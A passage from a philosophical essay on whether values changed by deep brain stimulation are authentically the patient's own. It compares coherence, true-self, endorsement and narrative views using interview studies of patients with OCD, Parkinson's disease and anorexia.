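Tobia considers two interpretations. On the first, direction is relevant to identity, and people are right to take it into account. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why a Gage who has become cruel still seems to have the same relatives and owe the same taxes. They could say that there are several kinds of identity and that only some of them depend on direction. On the second interpretation, direction is irrelevant and distorts people's judgment. "He's no longer Gage" may just be an exaggeration, like "I'm not myself today".

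The second interpretation seems better for deciding whose values someone has, because people disagree about which changes are improvements. A socialist may think the older Russian has been corrupted, while his conservative brother thinks he has finally come to his senses, but neither opinion shows whether the Russian's new politics are his own. The first interpretation has some merit when brain damage makes a person crueller by leaving them less able to notice or respond to suffering. But in that case the lost ability is what matters, and it would also matter if the damage made the person easier to live with.

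*Flowers for Algernon*, a novel that Tobia discusses, shows how strong the asymmetry can be. Charlie Gordon, who has a mental disability, becomes exceptionally intelligent after surgery, but the effect wears off. One critic sees the intelligent Charlie as the real one, whom the disability had suppressed, and another describes the decline as a moment of death. Yet Charlie ends up much as he began, so the rise and the fall are about equally large. The intelligent Charlie is also more selfish and cruel, which readers can easily overlook if they assume that greater intelligence is an improvement.

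Tobia suggests adapting a test by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in which one imagines an equally large change in the opposite direction and asks whether one would judge it the same way. Adrian's wife could ask whether he would still have seemed like a different man if the stimulation had changed him from tactless to considerate. If not, her complaint is probably about his behaviour rather than his identity, though it may be just as serious.

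### An offender who has changed

Tesink (2025), in *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders*, applies Parfit's degrees of connectedness to punishment. Some countries already give sex offenders drugs that suppress testosterone, and researchers have reported reducing aggression in offenders with electrical stimulation through the scalp. Tesink imagines a man who receives a ten-year sentence for several violent crimes, accepts such a treatment, and then must serve the rest of his sentence. If the treatment weakens his connections to the man who committed the crimes, he has survived only partially, in Parfit's terms, and is less to blame for the crimes. Most theories of punishment limit how severe a sentence can be by how much the person is to blame, so the court may have to shorten his. Parole would not solve the problem, because parole boards mainly consider whether a prisoner is dangerous.

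The treatment might not affect his memories or most of his beliefs. But Tesink argues that it would target the traits that made him blameworthy, such as aggression and poor impulse control, so even a small overall loss of connectedness could greatly reduce his blame. Like Witt and colleagues, Tesink gives some connections more weight than others, but Tesink's weights depend on the purpose. For blame, the connections that matter are those that bear on the crime, which may not be the ones that support the rest of his outlook.

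One objection is that an engineered change is not real moral reform. Tesink replies that people can come to own such changes, and that a loss of connectedness weakens blame whatever its cause. The second reply implies that if the treatment went wrong and made a remorseful offender callous, he too should be less to blame, because he would also have lost connections to the man who committed the crime. But few people would want to release him early for losing his remorse.

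### Large changes that are one's own, and small ones that are not

Doctors have good reason to look into a change that is large or affects core attitudes, but the size of a change doesn't show whether the patient wanted it or recognizes it as their own. Leggett's implant made her feel like a new person, and she wanted to keep it. P17's stronger sexual desire was a fairly small change, yet it felt alien to her.

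Giving core attitudes more weight doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one woman loses her faith after years of reading and argument, and another loses the same faith within a week of a clinician turning up the current in her brain stimulator. On the core-periphery model, the two changes are equally deep if the same hopes and reasons go with them. How they came about makes no difference, because Witt and colleagues define the core without regard to its origin. In their view, a person can get core attitudes from upbringing, manipulation or brain stimulation.

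A defender of the view might reply that the first woman changed slowly and stayed strongly connected to herself at every stage. But the same is true of the offender in Holmen's gradual programme, and a clinician could remove the second woman's faith just as slowly by raising the current a little each month.

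## The view that values must fit who the person really is

When a change in stimulation current takes away a woman's faith, her new outlook may not seem authentically her own because it does not fit who she really is. This idea is close to how patients talk. They say "I feel like myself" or "that wasn't me" far more often than they mention psychological connections. However, it is difficult to say what makes up the real person that a new value must fit.

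### Finding a self and making one

On one classic account, the real self already exists, and people live authentically by discovering it and acting on it. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) call this the essentialist conception in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*. On the existentialist conception, people create themselves by choosing which traits and commitments to stand by, rather than discovering a self that already exists.

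Suppose a patient says she has become more herself since her brain stimulation began. If the self is something to discover, she is claiming that her illness had hidden part of her and the treatment uncovered it. She could be wrong, just as people can be wrong about their own motives, and an old friend might know better. If the self is something she makes, she is partly announcing a decision. It doesn't matter whether she was ever like this before, as long as she now accepts this way of living as her own. But the stimulation may have influenced that decision, which is a worry for this view.

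*Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer 2011) starts from patients' feelings of being themselves or being alienated, and leaves open which account is right. Some patients with Parkinson's disease feel like themselves only under stimulation, and look back on their life with the disease as a time of alienation. Others feel that the stimulation took their real selves away. Kraemer rejects the objection that "authentic" is just another word for feeling good, because people can feel like themselves without enjoying it and can feel alienated while comfortable. The participants in the Dutch interviews who disliked their new assertiveness but considered it their own are examples of feeling like oneself without enjoying it.

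The feeling of being one's true self is ambiguous. Kraemer mentions stories of people who say that an enhancement restored their true self, when in fact they had reached an ideal they had never lived up to before. A woman who has always been shy might become confident under stimulation and say "this is the real me", meaning the person she always wanted to be. On the essentialist account, she may be mistaking a wish for a discovery about herself. On the existentialist account, becoming the person she wants to be may be all that authenticity requires.

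Few people in the debate about brain stimulation now defend either account in its pure form. Pugh and colleagues adopt a compromise from the philosopher Neil Levy, who holds that people have talents and dispositions that suit them to some lives better than others, but can also change, though only partly and with difficulty. Their main opponents broadly agree. The two sides disagree about whether a value needs the right kind of history to be authentic.

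### Whether an authentic value needs a history

Nyholm and O'Neill (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self*, argue that ethicists have worried too much about whether stimulation breaks the continuity of a life. Families and patients also care about the patient's true self, and treatment can help with that as well as harm it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

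- Premise 1: If a woman has had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for decades, it might fit her past best if she went on having obsessions and compulsions.
- Premise 2: It nevertheless makes sense to think that her real self would be better served by getting rid of them.
- Conclusion: How well a state fits a person's past is one question, and how well it expresses her true self is another. The second question can be asked about a single moment.

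They therefore call the true self a "synchronic" notion, meaning one that applies at a single time. On their account, people can express their true selves to varying degrees, and a radical change can increase that degree. Which features belong to the true self depends importantly on what the person values.

Pugh and colleagues accept most of this, including that a patient can reject large parts of her own past. They object to the single moment. The philosophers Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope had complained that someone who is struggling to tell which of her desires are authentic learns little from hearing that any desire will count if she commits herself to it after careful reflection. She wanted to know what to commit herself to. Pugh and colleagues think that a purely synchronic account has the same problem:

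- Premise 1: At a single moment, a patient can check a value only against the values she has at that moment.
- Premise 2: After an intervention on her brain, those are the values in question.
- Premise 3: Values that she has held for a long time, and for reasons, give her something else to check against.
- Conclusion: A new value is authentic if it coheres with her other values and rational beliefs, and if she reached it through changes that made sense to her in the light of values she already had.

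This idea of coherence comes from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom. Roughly, attitudes cohere if a person can hold them together without conflict. When two desires conflict, she has to decide which is more worth satisfying, given everything else she values and believes. Ekstrom identifies the true self with the attitudes that cohere for three reasons: they tend to last because reasons support them, the person can defend them against challenges, and she feels comfortable owning them.

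Pugh and colleagues' main example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol* who becomes generous after ghosts visit him. An essentialist can say that Scrooge was never really a miser and that the ghosts helped him find this out. They prefer a reading without a hidden generous self. The ghosts show Scrooge that he will die alone and despised, and this moves him because he already thinks that is a bad way to die. He gives up one value because of another he keeps. Pugh and colleagues compare this to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on. Over a lifetime, a person could replace every value in this way and remain authentic.

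This test can distinguish between two women who lose the same faith, which counting psychological connections could not do. The woman who stopped believing after years of reading presumably cared about the truth throughout the change, which gave her a reason to follow the arguments. The woman whose clinician turned up the current had no such reason, and would not have had one even if the clinician had raised it a little each month.

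A change that comes directly from a drug or brain stimulation can still pass the test. If a woman agrees to stimulation because she wants to care less about being thin, and it works, she can understand her new attitude in light of her earlier wish, even if she can't follow what happened in her brain. This seems right, but consent to a treatment covers only some of its effects. Janet, in the Dutch interviews, had reason to want relief from her compulsions, but that doesn't make her loss of interest in other people any easier to understand.

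Pugh and colleagues also argue that inauthentic values are more worrying than inauthentic traits. They describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual after surgery and insisted that his partner satisfy him. Once satisfied, he returned to his normal self and realized that he had urges he did not want and could not control. Because he could still judge the urges by his own values, he could decide whether better movement was worth living with them. A patient whose values have changed may no longer be able to make that decision.

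Their example of changed values, apathy, is less convincing. They define valuing something as believing that it is good, in the sense that there are reasons to pursue it. An apathetic man may still believe that his work and his grandchildren are good but feel no urge to act on that belief. In that case he has lost motivation, but his values have not changed. Their practical point still holds. Someone who no longer cares about much may not care about his apathy either, so his doctors should be slow to rely on his wish to leave the settings alone.

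In *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value*, a reply to an article with the same main title, Nyholm and O'Neill (2017) agree that coherence matters but deny that history does. They think that to decide between two values, a person only needs to see which one coheres better with the rest of what she thinks and wants, whether the rest is old or new. They also suspect that people who get guidance from the idea of a true self rarely get it from coherence, and more often have a particular value they want to live by or some idea of what they are like.

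If stimulation changes only one of a patient's values, the change may well be detectable from a conflict with her other values, even if no one asks how long she has held them. But if a new setting changed many of her values at once, and the new ones supported one another, the problem would show up only when her present attitudes were compared with last year's. Nyholm and O'Neill describe the more authentic feature as the one that coheres with the person's "earlier positions", so their own view depends partly on her history. Pugh and colleagues therefore seem to be right on this point, although no patient described so far had such a complete change.

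### Anorexia nervosa

Anorexia nervosa is a harder test of both pairs of arguments. People with this eating disorder restrict their food until they are dangerously thin, and researchers have tried DBS as an experimental treatment. People with compulsions often don't want them, but the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues found that some patients with anorexia value extreme thinness above everything else, including their own safety. The illness has helped shape the values by which these patients would judge a treatment for it.

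Patients disagree about what it means for values to fit who a person really is. According to Erler and Hope, some regard the healthy self as authentic and the disorder as foreign to it, while others regard the disorder as part of who they are. Some feel that they have two equally authentic selves. Others reject traits that come from medication, and some think authenticity is irrelevant because what matters is which life is better.

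Tan and colleagues suggest that the value patients with anorexia place on thinness is a "pathological value", which cannot be authentic because it belongs to the illness. This gives clinicians a clear rule, but Pugh and colleagues reject it because it lets clinicians overrule any patient who says the value is hers, however good her reasons. They also do not simply take the patient's word, because patients with anorexia are often torn about whether the value is their own and change their minds. They would ask why she wants to be so thin, whether her reasons have any basis in reality, and how the wish relates to other things she has long cared about. In earlier work, they proposed that patients receiving brain stimulation should think about the resulting changes both with the current on and with it off, and see what they accept over time.

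A woman who has been ill for twenty years might admire self-control, have chosen friends and work that suit her routines, and be able to explain how her low weight fits in with all this. Pugh and colleagues accept that she could authentically value her low weight. This is uncomfortable, since that value might kill her. However, a value can be a person's own and still be very bad for her, and it is more honest to say that she needs treatment because she is in danger than to tell her that the value is not really hers.

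A woman with anorexia might move between two states of mind. In one, she sees her anorexia as a health problem and wants help, while in the other she values thinness more than staying alive. Nyholm and O'Neill point out that she could become more coherent by settling into either, so coherence doesn't tell her which is more authentic. Pugh and colleagues concede that there is no easy answer, because any value she might use to choose between the two belongs to one of them. They suggest that other people can help by drawing her attention to what is at stake, and add that an essentialist who believes there is a correct answer must still explain how to find it.

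In their first article, Nyholm and O'Neill proposed favouring the state of mind whose values other people regard as sensible or legitimate, even if they don't share them. They later called such values "tolerable". Pugh and colleagues asked why other people's opinions should reveal anything about this woman's true self. Authenticity appeals to people largely because they value individuality, which John Stuart Mill defended against the pressure of custom. If doctors may call the conventional values her real ones, they can do what they think is good for her and describe it as respect for her autonomy.

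The reply is based on families:

- Premise 1: People form and maintain relationships largely on the basis of shared values.
- Premise 2: When the patient values thinness above her own safety, and looks down on anyone she considers fat, she and her family are likely to feel alienated from each other.
- Premise 3: In her other state of mind, they share more values and can get on better.
- Conclusion: For the sake of the relationship, she and her family have reason to see the second state of mind as closer to her true self.

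Nyholm and O'Neill support the first premise by citing Cicero on friendship and theories that morality evolved because people needed to cooperate. They apply the conclusion only to patients without stable values of their own, and their first article considered only patients who want treatment in at least one state of mind. Even then, they say, authenticity should not override other considerations, such as autonomy and medical benefit. They also say that families should leave the patient room to interpret the shared values. For example, she might agree with her parents that health matters but decide for herself what a healthy life looks like.

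These limits make the proposal more humane, but they don't make the argument sound. The premises give the family, and perhaps the patient, a reason to hope that the second state of mind prevails. They don't show that it is more truly hers. A devout man who is attracted to men might accept this at some times and believe at others that it is a sin. If his relatives can tolerate only the second attitude, he will get on better with them when he holds it, but that is a poor reason to call it his true self. Nyholm and O'Neill could reply that most people outside his family regard the first attitude as reasonable. But this may be true where he lives and false in another country, and he would be the same man in both.

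### How patients decide

Most writing on these questions is argument rather than evidence. Of the 77 works that Shaw and colleagues reviewed, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews and similar texts, and only 10 were interview studies. This makes the interviews by de Haan and colleagues, who asked patients how they had tried to answer the question themselves, especially useful. Of the 18 participants, 13 felt they had become more themselves and 4 felt unchanged. Twelve had thought about how to tell side effects from signs of becoming more themselves.

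The most common strategy, which nine participants used, was to compare themselves with how they had been before the disorder began. One man had grown livelier and made more jokes, and remembered being like that as a child. Another felt he was returning to the boy he had been until the last year of elementary school, though he partly credited therapy.

The participants also used three other strategies, sometimes together. Several relied on people who had known them for a long time. One man's sister, six years older, watched him at a few birthday parties and said she was seeing the cheerful, mischievous boy from the old days again. Adrian judged by his resemblance to his father. One woman judged by how pleased she was with her new behaviour, though not strictly, since she also accepted as her own some outspokenness that she disliked.

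Patients can sensibly look for a self that illness has hidden by comparing themselves with who they were before it. This probably works best for diseases that start late. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a study of patients and family caregivers, patients felt they had become more themselves because they identified more with the person they had been before the disease.

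Obsessive-compulsive disorder often begins in childhood or adolescence, before the person has had a healthy adult self to compare with. Adrian, who fell ill at 13, told the interviewers that he had arranged his habits, his surroundings and even his choice of friends around the disorder for 45 or 50 years, and that without it he would have become a totally different person. Healthy twelve-year-olds have few settled views about marriage, work or politics, so a man of 59 can't tell whether his views on them are authentic by remembering himself at twelve. He can try to imagine the adult he would have become without the disorder, but he could have turned out in many different ways.

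The problem also affects particular traits. A participant known as P1 had always had very little sexual desire and was alarmed when stimulation increased it. The new desire felt extreme and alien, and P1 wondered how other people coped with theirs. There was no way to tell from P1's past whether this was an excessive side effect or an ordinary level of desire, because P1 had never experienced normal desire before.

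Relatives can fill some gaps in memory, but a spouse who met the patient after the illness began never knew her without it. The comparison also doesn't explain why everything that came with the illness should count as foreign. Someone who has lived with a disorder for decades may have become patient or sympathetic because of it, and may have good reason to keep those qualities after the symptoms have gone. The coherence test has an advantage here because its criteria are whether the patient's values support one another and how she came to hold them, so a value she developed during her illness can pass.

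### Calling "true" whatever one approves of

A more general objection is that people may use "true self" for whatever they think is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The observers' own moral values also influenced their answers. When a person's same-sex desire conflicted with a belief that such desire is wrong, liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to the true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief to it.

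FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, another entry in the online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Lee and Feldman in 2025. According to PCI RR, a service that reviews study plans before researchers carry them out, none of the data existed when the plan was accepted in principle. Changes for the better again seemed to reflect the true self more than changes for the worse, but the effect was smaller. In the version where participants had to choose between answers, the effect was still large, with a partial eta squared (a standard measure of effect size) of 0.20, compared with 0.39 in the original.

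The objection applies to patients as well as observers. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017) report that people see the true self as moral and good whether they are judging themselves or someone else, and that this holds across cultures. When a patient says the kinder person she has become is the real her, she may be expressing approval more than reporting a discovery. Her husband may likewise be expressing disapproval when he says her new temper isn't her.

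Pugh and colleagues reply that findings about how people judge authenticity do not show what authenticity is. A person's true self could be unpleasant, even if nobody likes to think so. Their coherence test can also give answers that go against the bias. In a reversed version of Scrooge's story, ghosts show a generous man that he will grow old in poverty. He has always dreaded depending on others, so he decides to hoard his money. Most people would probably say that he had lost his true self, but his change makes as much sense given his earlier values as Scrooge's did, so by the coherence test it is just as authentic. Nyholm and O'Neill can respond differently, because they set out to describe the concept that patients and families use and did not claim that a true self exists independently of it. But if this concept mostly reflects what people approve of, it is harder to see why it should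 guide treatment.

The reply defends the definition better than it guards against mistakes in applying it. To use the coherence test, someone has to work out what the patient valued before the change. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, point to evidence that people's beliefs about what someone values depend partly on whether they think the person's behaviour is good. A family that remembers a generous father may therefore give too much weight to his generosity and forget how much he also cared about money. Asking the patient and relatives for specific memories of what he did, and what he gave up to do it, would probably help more than asking which version of him was real.

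## The view that the person must endorse the change

On the endorsement view, a changed value is a person's own if she accepts it on reflection. What the patient thinks of the change now therefore matters most. Relatives' memories can help to show what she used to value, but they leave out her current opinion. The view needs no theory of the true self, and it doesn't let doctors or relatives tell a thoughtful adult who she really is. Its main difficulty is that stimulation may change a patient's judgment along with the traits she is judging.

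### Liking a change and accepting it

In the simplest version of this view, all that matters is whether the patient thinks the change is good. Synofzik and Schlaepfer (2008), in *Stimulating personality*, argue that the concept of personality gives doctors no useful guidance. They would rely instead on the medical ethics principles of benefiting patients, not harming them and respecting their autonomy. De Haan and colleagues take this to mean that only the patient's own verdict on a change ultimately counts ethically.

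But patients can call a change good simply because they enjoy it. *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) discusses a case that the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described to a Dutch newspaper. His patient, a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder, asked him to keep a stimulator setting that did nothing for her compulsions but had suddenly made her very happy. Denys refused and switched the device off, saying that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy.

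Schermer doubts that the goals of medicine are quite so narrow, but also argues that feeling good is not the same as being better off, and thinks this woman probably wasn't better off. Neither point settles whether the happiness was hers. She plainly liked it, but the story leaves out what she thought of being someone who could be this happy while her compulsions were as bad as ever.

A person may also like a change only briefly. Patient 09, one of the Australians with Parkinson's disease whom Gilbert and colleagues interviewed, felt 15 years younger after her operation. She was so confident of her strength that she tried to move a pool table. She ruptured a disc in her back, spent two months in a wheelchair and afterwards blamed the stimulation. If her doctors had asked the day before the injury, she would probably have said the change was wonderful.

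People sometimes accept one part of a change and reject another. Patient 11 said that stimulation had restored who he was, but he also had what he called "emotional incontinence". It embarrassed him, and he would have asked his doctors to stop it if he could. A doctor who asked him only whether he was happy with the treatment would have missed this.

In Science News' *There's a stigma around brain implants and other depression treatments*, Emily, a woman with depression, said she didn't know which of her selves was correct, only which one she liked better. She also gave a reason that goes beyond liking, saying that she could now focus on the things she really cared about and that this was where her self lay.

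### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is the classic attempt to explain what acceptance adds to liking. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt focuses on second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, without wanting to give in to it. He has a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition in favour of it.

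Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stop, and wants to act on that desire. He identifies with the desire to stop, so when he takes the drug anyway, the craving moves him like a force from outside. The willing addict is glad to be addicted and would try to bring the craving back if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

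Pugh compares the unwilling addict to patients such as the elderly man with unwanted sexual urges. The wanton also has a clinical counterpart. In earlier interviews by de Haan and colleagues, several patients said they had become more careless in general. They also worried little about how they had changed, although their partners sometimes worried. If carelessness explains their lack of concern, they had not endorsed the changes, and their doctors should not mistake a lack of complaints for acceptance.

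According to de Haan and colleagues, Schermer applies Frankfurt's account directly to brain stimulation, so that a change is alien to a patient if she does not identify with it. They object, following Witt and colleagues, that this makes identity too much a matter of choice, because people discover some of their traits rather than choose them. This objection seems weak, because people can endorse what they did not choose. The Dutch patients who accepted their unwelcome assertiveness as their own acknowledged something about themselves without making a choice.

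### Why a second desire should settle the matter

A more serious objection is that Frankfurt makes a desire a person's own by adding another desire, which may be no more her own than the first. The argument leads to a regress:

- Premise 1: A woman's desire is her own only if she endorses it.
- Premise 2: To endorse it is to have a second-order desire in its favour.
- Premise 3: A second-order desire that is not her own can't make another desire hers.
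- Conclusion: She needs a third-order desire to endorse the second-order one, a fourth-order desire to endorse the third, and so on without end.

Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Watson objected in *Free Agency* that this is arbitrary, because second-order desires are only more desires and it is unclear why they in particular should represent the person. Watson appealed instead to what the person values.

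In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but if she has reached the same answer several times and expects further checks to agree, stopping is not arbitrary. He later described the stopping point as a kind of satisfaction, in which she has no inclination to change her condition.

Requiring the person to endorse the change is sensible for most people, but less reassuring for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A man who checks the stove forty times lacks the confidence that lets other people stop. If brain stimulation gives him that confidence, he will be right to stop, because the stove was already off. But the same stimulation might make him just as confident about things he ought to question, such as a new temper. His endorsement of the change may therefore be an effect of the stimulation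 rather than the result of careful thought.

### Endorsement that the device produced

If the current makes a man want to gamble and also makes him glad to be a gambler, he identifies with his desire as fully as someone who came to love gambling unaided. Frankfurt accepted this in *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), where he argued that people who identify with what moves them to act are responsible for the action, however the identification came about. As a view of when a value is a person's own, this seems to me too permissive, since a surgeon could then make any value the patient's own by implanting approval of it at the same time.

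None of the patients described so far clearly had both an implanted desire and an implanted approval of it. But some evidence suggests that patients can miss changes in themselves. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of 40 people with Parkinson's disease. Three months after surgery, close relatives reported that the patients had become less likely to think before they acted, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged in this respect. The relatives may have been wrong, but patients who had become less reflective would also be less likely to notice the change.

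Pugh and colleagues note that doctors in psychiatry may use stimulation to change values, beliefs or emotional responses that they consider part of a patient's disorder. If this worked for a woman with anorexia, she would come to value her health above being thin, and would presumably approve of the change. Her approval would be weak evidence that the new value was her own, because she would also approve if the treatment had simply imposed her doctors' values on her.

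### Asking how the value arose

The philosopher John Christman tries to solve this problem by making endorsement depend on how the person came to have the desire. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asks whether she resisted the process that gave her the desire, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention. Nothing may inhibit her reflection, which must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the value after reflecting on how it arose.

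The later question is better because someone can value a trait without having welcomed its cause. A woman who learned patience from decades of obsessive-compulsive disorder may be glad to be patient, even though she would certainly have resisted the disorder if given the chance.

The test works well for the two imaginary women who lost their faith. The woman whose clinician turned up the current may think she finally saw through the arguments for religion. If she learns what the current did, she will probably realize that she had no good reason to change her mind, and will want to reconsider. The other woman could learn everything about how she changed her mind and still stand by her conclusion.

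Knowing the cause does not always make people reject a change. Adrian, the Johnny Cash fan, presumably knew what had changed his manner and still considered it his own, so he seems to pass the main part of Christman's test. But he failed to notice when he annoyed people, so he may have lacked some of the information he needed to judge his new manner. The factory supervisor is harder to assess, because he never accepted that stimulation had anything to do with his mania. His doctors could only guess what he would think if he accepted it.

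Christman's test has a problem when stimulation changes the standards by which a person judges how their values changed. Suppose a man becomes ruthlessly ambitious after a change to his stimulator's settings. He learns the cause, thinks it over clearly and is delighted, because he now believes that anything that makes a man ambitious is good for him. His reflection is not inhibited in the ordinary sense, so he passes the test. To exclude him, Christman would have to add that he must judge the change by standards that the device did not give him.

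That is a reasonable addition, but it requires comparing his new values with his old ones, much as the coherence test does. His endorsement therefore no longer settles the matter by itself.

### Before the change, after it, or both

"The patient endorsed it" can mean that she accepted the change before it happened, that she accepts it now, or both. Before and after can be hard to separate. As Pugh points out, brain stimulation is a continuing treatment that needs consent at several points, so each new setting has its own before and after. But these are three different criteria, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

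Endorsement beforehand has the advantage that the device cannot have influenced it. Suppose a children's nurse who lies awake thinking about her patients agrees to stimulation that will make her less affected by their suffering. Her doctors describe the result accurately, and she considers it for months before deciding. A year later a child dies on her ward, and she is appalled to find that she feels almost nothing. She asks her doctors to turn the device off.

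If endorsement beforehand is enough, her indifference is authentically hers, whatever she says about it now. It seems more accurate to say that she consented to something she has since disowned. (The Dutch patient, by contrast, accepted his mania only as the price of being able to move.)

Endorsement afterwards gives the right answer about the nurse, but it is too permissive when the device has altered the patient's judgment. Suppose, going beyond the real case, that Denys had left the young woman's setting alone, and that the current made her pleased with whatever she was doing. She still washes her hands for six hours a day, as she did before the operation. She used to hate it, but now she tells her doctors that she is happy to be someone who washes. By this criterion, the compulsion she wanted them to cure now counts as her own.

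Someone might therefore require both. This rules out the nurse's indifference and the contented washing, but it also rules out good changes that nobody could have foreseen. Imagine a man who has had severe compulsions since he was eight and agrees to surgery because he wants to be able to leave the house. Two years later he is volunteering at a hospice. He has discovered that he cares a great deal about dying people, and he can explain why. He never endorsed this value beforehand because it had never crossed his mind, but it would be strange to tell him that it is not his.

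A weaker version might require only that he would not have objected if someone had described his future to him. But a man who barely left the house might have found the idea of sitting with the dying unbearable, and his objection would be better evidence about his illness than about whether the value is his own.

### Choosing a life one cannot yet imagine

It may be impossible to tell a person enough about a change in advance for their endorsement to be informed. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people what something is like in a way no description can, and that some also change what they care about most. Having a first child can do both. People usually make big decisions by imagining how each outcome would be for them and comparing the results. They can't do that with these experiences, because they don't know what the new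 life would be like, and living it may change their preferences.

Recovery from a long illness can be like this. Bosanac, Hamilton and colleagues, in *Identity challenges and ‘burden of normality’ after DBS for severe OCD* (2018), interviewed a 30-year-old man and his father a year after the man's surgery. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, in *Adolescent OCD Patient and Caregiver Perspectives on Identity, Authenticity, and Normalcy* (2024), discuss him as "Mr. A".

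Before the operation, Mr. A could not live alone or look after himself. Eight months later, his score on a standard symptom scale had fallen from 30 to 6, below the level of clinical illness. While ill, he had hoped to go to college and start dating. He went so far beyond those goals that he struggled to work out who he was. The disorder had given him a set way of reacting to every situation, and without it he did not know how to react. He found this very distressing and thought future patients should have support before and after surgery.

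Mr. A's case supports Paul only in part. He couldn't judge in advance how it would feel to live without the old rules, but he knew he wanted to be well.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. A patient who says yes has endorsed the discovery beforehand. This endorsement would cover the hospice volunteer, but also every other outcome, including ones the patient comes to hate, so it can't show which of the resulting values are the patient's own.

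Richard Pettigrew replied in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that people can treat uncertainty about what they will value like any other uncertainty. Suppose a woman gives her present life a value of 0. From what other patients say, she thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value life with stimulation at 10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −10. The expected value of stimulation is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, which is higher than the value of her present life. She can therefore rationally choose stimulation without being able to imagine life with it.

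Paul worries that the woman would be relying on other people's experience in place of her own point of view. But people often do this sensibly, for example when they emigrate to a country they have never seen. A bigger problem is where to get the probabilities. Most patients in the Dutch interviews felt more themselves, but de Haan and colleagues deliberately chose as varied a group as they could, so a new patient can't infer her odds from their results. Patients would also give very positive reports if stimulation made them content with whatever happened to them. Pettigrew's method can show that the woman has good reason to go ahead, but it takes her later satisfaction at face value.

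### What adolescents expected

Smith and colleagues interviewed American adolescents with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and their caregivers, asking them to judge the effects of stimulation in advance. At the time, doctors in the United States could offer the treatment for this disorder only to adults. The results cover 19 adolescents and 21 caregivers.

All 19 adolescents expected stimulation to affect their identity, compared with 11 of the caregivers. The question may have encouraged the adolescents to answer this way, because it began with the statement that adolescence is a key period for identity formation. Eleven of them thought the effect could be good. One hoped to "find out who I am without the OCD", which is very close to the kind of reason Paul recommends.

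Nine adolescents worried about getting better in this way. One expected to look back on their former self as weak, and another thought patients might wonder what their character would have been like if they had worked through therapy and all the struggle. No caregiver mentioned this worry. Smith and colleagues describe it as a fear of "cheating", and answer that doctors use stimulation only as a last resort, so these patients would already have tried therapy. That answers the fear of taking a shortcut, but a girl whom therapy has failed may still care how she recovered. She might welcome her recovery and still wish it had come about differently. Christman's later test allows for this, since that wish need not make her feel alienated from the recovery.

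Fourteen adolescents expected stimulation to affect their authenticity, and 12 of them feared it would do harm, mostly because their emotions might seem to come from the device or because they might feel controlled. Of the 21 caregivers, nine expected some effect and six of those were concerned. By contrast, none of the adults whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed after surgery felt alienated by having the device in their bodies, and one compared it to a new hip that one forgets about. Some did find particular changes alien, as the adolescents feared. Because the two groups differ in age and country, the comparison can't show that the adolescents were wrong, but it is a reason not to treat their fears as predictions.

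One adolescent worried about losing the disorder itself. "I can’t imagine myself without OCD," the patient said, comparing it to a friend's autism. If a person must endorse a change beforehand, a cure could leave this patient with a life that is not their own, however much they came to like it.

The Australian interviews are somewhat reassuring. Gilbert and colleagues found that none of the four patients who had felt that Parkinson's disease did not intrude on their lives felt estranged from themselves after surgery, whereas eight of the other 13 did to some degree. One of the four had called the disease part of him. But four patients is a very small sample, and they still had Parkinson's disease after the operation, whereas successful treatment would take away most of what the adolescent identified with.

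## The view that the change must fit into one life story

On the narrative view, a changed value is a person's own if the change fits into one intelligible life story that the person can tell truthfully. The imaginary hospice volunteer never endorsed his concern for dying people beforehand, but he can tell such a story. He chose surgery so that he could leave the house, looked for something useful to do, and grew attached to the people he met at the hospice. Unlike the view that requires endorsement beforehand, the narrative view allows for changes that nobody foresaw. Its main difficulty is that the same change may fit into several stories, and only some of them treat the new value as the person's own.

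### Living a life as a story

Marya Schechtman developed the version of this view that most writers on brain stimulation use. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she argues that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as stories, and that a trait or experience belongs to someone because it has a place in the story they live by.

Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, describes a person's life story as a largely implicit sense of being at a certain point in an unfolding life. The person doesn't have to recite it, even silently. Walking through the same grocery store is a different experience for someone who has always been poor than for someone who never had to worry about money.

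Not just any story will do. As de Haan and colleagues explain, Schechtman sets two constraints:

- The articulation constraint requires people to be able to give the basic facts of their lives and explain how these hang together, including why they acted as they did. They don't have to narrate a whole life, but they must be able to explain parts of it.
- The reality constraint requires the story to agree with basic observable facts about the world. Trivial mistakes don't matter.

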